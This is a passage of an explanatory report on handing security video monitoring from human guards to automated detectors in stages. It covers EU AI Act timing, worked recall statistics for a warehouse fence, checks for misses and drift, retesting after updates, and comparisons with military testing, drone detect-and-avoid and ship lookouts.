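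According to the Austrian regulator RTR, safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity can also be high-risk. A system that warns drivers of stopped vehicles on an EU motorway could therefore fall under the duty, while a fence detector at an ordinary warehouse probably doesn't. A fence detector at a power station is harder to classify. European Commission guidance says a system that spots armed people, weapons or hazards isn't high-risk for that reason alone, but could be if it also has biometric functions. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't affect drone crews.

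The oversight duty isn't in force yet. An amending EU regulation sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include biometrics and critical infrastructure, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Organisations that use AI must already take measures to help their staff understand it, whether or not the system is high-risk, but they needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

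High-risk systems already in use before the relevant start date come under the new rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private operator that replaces the detection model in an old system might therefore bring that system under the oversight duty, and would also need to test its recall again.

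## Removing the human watch in stages

A site can end its human watch one duty at a time, starting with the cameras, hours and events for which it has the best evidence that automated detection is reliable. If the machine then fails, the guards have fewer duties to take back. The six milestones in the table are based on the tests and failures described so far and are not an existing standard.

| Milestone | Evidence required | Human duty that ends | Reason to go back |
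|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written event definitions | Two people who mark the same site video separately agree on nearly every event | None | Guards keep reporting things that the definitions leave out |
| 2. Test on unseen video | The machine meets preset limits for recall, false alarms and delay on site video that its supplier has never had | None | The definitions, the camera or the software change |
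| 3. Shadow running at the site | On live video, the machine is non-inferior to the guards and stays within its false-alarm limit | None | Live results fall well below those on recordings |
| 4. Machine alarms beside a full human watch | The machine and the guards who answer it reach a preset joint recall, in time to respond | None; guards also start answering alarms | Guards ignore alarms or reject too many true ones |
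| 5. Unattended watch for named events, cameras and hours | Milestones 1 to 4 for exactly those events, cameras and hours, and a rehearsed return to human viewing | Continuous viewing of those cameras during those hours | Too many missed staged events, a failed camera or an untested change |
| 6. Wider unattended watch | Six months of passed live tests at milestone 5, and separate tests for each added event, camera and period | Continuous viewing of the added cameras | As for milestone 5, on every camera that could share the fault |

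The guards keep all their duties through the first four milestones, so the owner pays for both them and the machine for several months. The owner can measure the human baseline only until the guards start seeing the alarms, so skipping shadow running and showing them the alarms at once would save money but prevent that measurement.

### The north fence up to shadow running

The warehouse has nine cameras and two guards on each shift, and its owner starts with the north fence. Two people separately mark 50 recorded clips of people at the fence and disagree about three, all of which show contractors. The owner rewrites the rule to count contractors as climbers. On six weeks of recordings the supplier has never had, the machine detects 18 of 20 climbs but only three of six people who cut through the fence. The owner adds a vibration sensor to detect cutting. Without it, the guards would still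 have to watch the camera for cutters, so no guard would be freed by having the machine detect climbers.

The next stage is 12 weeks of shadow running, in which the machine monitors the live video while the guards keep full responsibility and don't see its alarms. This reveals things that tests on recordings can't, such as dropped frames, an overloaded computer and the true delay before an alarm. A supervisor checks each alarm ten minutes after it is raised, so that someone can still respond to a burglary the guards have missed.

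During those weeks the owner also stages 60 climbs without warning the guards. Another 40 real climbs, each detected by a person or a machine, bring the total to 100.

| | Staged climbs (60) | Known real climbs (40) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine detected | 53 | 37 | 90 |
| Guards detected | 43 | 31 | 74 |

The machine detected 22 climbs that the guards missed, and the guards detected six that the machine missed. The machine's detection rate is therefore 16 percentage points higher, and with 95% confidence at least seven points higher. That lower bound would drop somewhat if results from the same actor or night are correlated.

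The owner gets this comparison without paying anyone to watch all 2,000 hours of video. Leaving out climbs that both the guards and the machine missed doesn't change which is better, but it makes both scores on real climbs too high. The owner should measure the machine's recall on the staged climbs, where it detected 53 out of 60, because the owner knows about all 60.

### From alarms to an unattended fence

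For the next two months, the guards see the alarms and keep watching the video. The owner stages another 60 climbs. The machine raises an alarm for 54, and the guards accept 50 of those within a minute, for a joint recall of 83%. With 95% confidence, the true figure is at least about 73%, above the 70% minimum the owner had set.

A one-minute delay is too long if an intruder can reach the warehouse door in 15 seconds. Instead of demanding a faster machine, the owner fits a door that takes several minutes to force.

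The guards then stop watching the fence on weekdays from eight in the morning to six in the evening. The picture is best during those hours, and people working in the yard might notice an intruder the system misses. This saves almost nothing, because the same two guards still watch the other eight cameras. After six months, and separate tests on infrared pictures and on each new camera, the owner extends the arrangement to nights and to seven more cameras. One guard moves to patrols, and the other answers alarms and watches the loading gate, where a theft by a driver looks much like a delivery.

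### Finding misses once nobody is watching

The obvious way to find misses after the handover is to review recordings chosen at random. If a reviewer watches 1,000 random hours and finds no miss, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about three per 1,000 hours.

On the north fence, with 20 climbs in that time, this would mean a recall of at least 85%, provided that the reviewer doesn't miss climbs too. On a camera with one event per 1,000 hours, the result is useless, because a machine that missed everything would be well within the limit. To show that a machine on that camera misses no more than one event in ten, somebody would have to review 30,000 hours of video without finding a miss, which would take one person almost 18 years.

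Reviewers can save time by checking moments when the machine's score fell just below the alarm threshold. This finds people who nearly triggered an alarm, but not those who scored far lower, such as someone the machine classified as part of a hedge. A site therefore needs other methods, though each also misses certain kinds of events.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
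| Random review | The rate of misses on a busy camera | Anything useful on a camera with very rare events |
| Unannounced staged events | Whether the cameras, software and guards work together today | Misses of events that nobody thought to stage, or of intruders more careful than the actors |
| Reports from patrols, police, neighbours and stock checks | Real misses, including unforeseen kinds | Intruders who left no trace and met nobody |
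| A second, different detector | Real misses soon after they happen | Events that both detectors miss |

Staged events test the guards' response as well as the detection, but only if the guards don't know about them in advance. One supervisor has to know, so that nobody gets hurt and the police don't arrest the actor. On a quiet camera with six staged climbs a month and a real one every six weeks, about nine in ten true alarms would be drills, and a guard might reasonably stop hurrying. The guards should learn that an alarm was a drill only after they have responded in full.

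Reports from other sources arrive late. If the warehouse counts its stock every three months and deletes video after 30 days, it may discover a theft after the footage is gone. The owner should keep recordings for longer than the gap between counts, if privacy rules allow.

The vibration sensor on the fence can also serve as the second detector, because climbers shake the fence. Suppose it reports 16 climbs that a guard confirms on video, and the camera system raised an alarm for 14 of them. That gives a rough recall of 88% without anyone watching live. The estimate is too high if the same conditions make both detectors miss climbs, as when a gale shakes both the fence and the camera. Someone who jumps over from the roof of a lorry might set off neither detector. A second video program would be a weaker check than the sensor, because it would rely on the same picture as the first.

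### Checks that run all the time

Software can compare each picture with a reference still and report a camera that is offline, covered or pointing the wrong way. A frozen picture can look normal, so detecting one requires something in view that changes, such as a small lamp that blinks once a minute. The IEC standard of February 2026 lists tests for detecting abnormal video and for self-inspection, and a buyer can ask for the results of both. A daily test alarm sent to the guard's screen checks the connection but not the detector.

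The number of alarms is another useful signal. The north fence normally produces about ten a week. If they occur independently, the count will be below four or above 17 in about one normal week in 40, so using those limits would cause few needless checks. An unusually high count could come from a spider on the lens, snow or a new light in the yard.

However, a normal number of alarms doesn't show that the machine is detecting people. Only three in ten of the fence's alarms are caused by climbers. If the machine stopped detecting people but kept reporting foxes and shadows, the average would fall from ten alarms a week to seven, and the lower limit would catch this in only about 8% of weeks.

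Slower changes in season and layout, such as low winter sun, leaves on a hedge or a parked trailer, can hide a climber while every automatic check passes. England's road operator had the same problem when trees grew in front of its radars. The warehouse stages ten test climbs at the start of each season, and a guard compares the camera view with the reference still every week.

Suppose that in the fourth month, between two of these weekly checks, a contractor stacks pallets against the fence. At the next check, the camera hasn't moved and the number of alarms is normal, but a tester climbs in behind the pallets without setting off an alarm. The guards go back to watching that camera until the pallets are gone.

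### Retesting after every software update

After an update, the old test results describe software the site no longer uses. The owner's contract should therefore forbid automatic updates and allow the site to keep the previous version.

The new version first runs on the stored recordings of past climbs, including those that the old version missed. If it misses 5% of the climbs that the old version detected, testing it on 90 of those climbs has about a 99% chance of revealing at least one miss. The two versions then run side by side on live video for two weeks. The guards receive only the old version's alarms, and a supervisor checks every disagreement between the versions. Only about seven real climbs would occur in two weeks, so the owner stages more.

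The owner should withhold part of the test set from the supplier and add new climbs every season, or the set will gradually stop resembling the site. Changes to the cameras' software or to video compression need the same test, even if the detector stays the same. An urgent security fix can't wait two weeks, so the owner can install it at once and have guards watch the cameras until the tests are done.

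### Restoring the human watch

The conditions for returning to human monitoring must be written down before the handover, because afterwards the owner will have a financial reason not to go back. Even a machine with good recall misses some staged events, so the limit on misses has to allow for chance. The table gives the probability that a test of ten independent staged climbs would send the guards back to the screens under each of two possible rules.

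| True joint recall | Go back after two or more misses in ten | Go back after three or more misses in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 7% |
| 70% | 85% | 62% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

The stricter rule would often recall the guards unnecessarily, but it is much better at detecting a moderate decline. The choice depends on how easily the guards can return. At the warehouse, the second guard is on patrol and can return to the screens in ten minutes, so the owner chooses the two-miss rule. A single miss is enough to restore human viewing of a camera if the cause persists, as with the pallets.

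Guards should resume watching every camera the fault could affect, which is one camera for a dirty lens but possibly all of them for a faulty update. If a camera is offline, the guard has to walk to the fence instead. The guard on duty should be free to restore the watch without asking anyone. Before the guards stop viewing again, the owner repeats the staged test from the fourth milestone, because a repair isn't evidence that detection has recovered.

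These returns work only if the guards can still monitor video. They may lose skill at searching it, so the owner has them rehearse a full return every few months.

### Military test practice

The US Department of Defense has rules that resemble parts of this sequence. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, separates four sets of data. Developers train a model on one set, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers. The testers withhold the fourth from the developers. This set shares no examples with the other three, includes conditions missing from the training data, and should grow over time.

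The manual also requires each programme to have a plan for monitoring changes in the design or surroundings after a system enters service, and criteria that trigger new tests. Testers must support automatic alerts and a way to revert to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also make sure somebody notices promptly when the incoming data drift away from the data the system was built on.

The manual requires measures such as precision and recall but leaves each programme to set its own pass marks. It also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it probably doesn't cover detectors built on vision-language models.

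According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter the output. Frequent changes to a system also make it hard to generalise from any one test. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous testing and certification for particular tasks, which is similar to handing over only named events.

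The National Academies expected users to judge an AI system against how well the work went before the system arrived. That amounts to a human baseline, but plans to cut monitoring don't always mention one. For example, Inside Defense reported on an Air Force request for information about AI surveillance of foreign nationals at Al Udeid, a base in Qatar. The Air Force thought it could cut in-person monitoring by up to 75%. The article gives the hours to be saved but no detection rate that the system would have to reach first.

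### Replacing the lookout for a drone

Aviation has gone further towards a numerical criterion. The pilot of a crewed aircraft must see and avoid other aircraft, but a drone has no pilot on board to do this. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), US operators need a waiver or exemption to fly a drone beyond their own sight, and must show how it will detect and avoid other aircraft. In *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Ryan (2026) reported that a general rule for such flights was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

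The criterion is a risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a bad outcome with the system / chance without it

For aircraft that don't broadcast their position, the accepted limits are 0.3 for a near mid-air collision and 0.5 for a loss of safe separation ("well clear"). Horizontally, the first means coming within about 500 feet and the second within about 2,000 feet. Of every 100 encounters that would end in a near collision without the system, no more than 30 may still do so with it. The measure covers the whole response, so detecting an aircraft but turning too late counts as a failure. This makes it closer to joint recall within a time limit than to the detector's recall.

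Researchers then checked these limits against human performance. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) describes flights in which student pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and met other aircraft on planned routes. The students learned the true purpose of the test only afterwards. A safety pilot beside them had a traffic display and could break off an encounter, much as a supervisor could stop a staged break-in.

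| Other aircraft | Encounters | Seen by the student |
|---|---|---|
| Small aeroplane, overtaken | 60 | 55 (92%) |
| Helicopter, overtaken | 33 | 15 (45%) |
| Helicopter, head-on | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Helicopter, crossing from the left | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Helicopter, crossing from the right | 11 | 4 (36%) |

A single average for these pilots would have been a poor baseline. They sat on the left, where the nose and instrument panel blocked much of the view to the right, which probably explains part of the difference between the crossings. ASSURE put models of the pilots' eyesight and attention into simulations of thousands of encounters and found risk ratios broadly in line with 0.3 and 0.5. The work is awaiting FAA review. It measured pilots in cockpits, so it doesn't show how a detector compares with an observer on the ground watching the sky around a drone.

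An earlier simulation, *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), put the near-collision risk ratio for two crewed aircraft looking out for each other between 0.004 and 0.24, below the 0.3 allowed for a drone. The study still judged the drone limit at least as safe, because a small drone that comes close to an aeroplane is less likely to hit it than another crewed aircraft would be. That argument is sound in principle, but the estimated collision risk for drones falls within the range for crewed aircraft, so the most attentive pairs of pilots would still have a lower collision risk.

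The limits apply only under stated conditions. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) covers drones up to 25 feet across and slower than 100 knots, in lower-risk airspace where they meet small crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. A video standard could likewise state the base rate at which its pass mark applies. The limits may also change, since ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* proposes to reconsider them in light of the research on pilots.

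### Ships' lookouts

The shipping industry has tried to remove a human lookout using much vaguer criteria. From 1991, ships could take part in trials in which the officer on watch was the only lookout at night. According to an account in Air Freight News from a company that sells lookout technology, results from about thirty ships indicated "at least the same degree of safety" as the usual arrangement, but governments were asked to stop the trials indefinitely. Thirty ships are too few to reveal much about the rate of rare accidents. If each had sailed for a year without a collision, the true rate could still have been one collision per ship every ten years.

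In 2024 the Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping proposed lifting the ban on such trials, as IBJ's *Shipowners call for IMO to withdraw solo night watch circular* (2024) reported. A limited search did not find the outcome. Jokela and Kauvo describe a research project on electronic lookouts that would leave a ship's bridge with fewer people, or none, only under set conditions and for set periods, much like an unattended watch for named hours.

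The International Maritime Organization has since adopted a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, in effect from 1 July 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* says the code aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* reports that the lookout provisions include a duty to "continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation" but no more specific standards, such as an ability to interpret sound signals. An inspector could check that a ship's system was monitoring continuously, but the duty sets no limit on how many vessels the system may miss.
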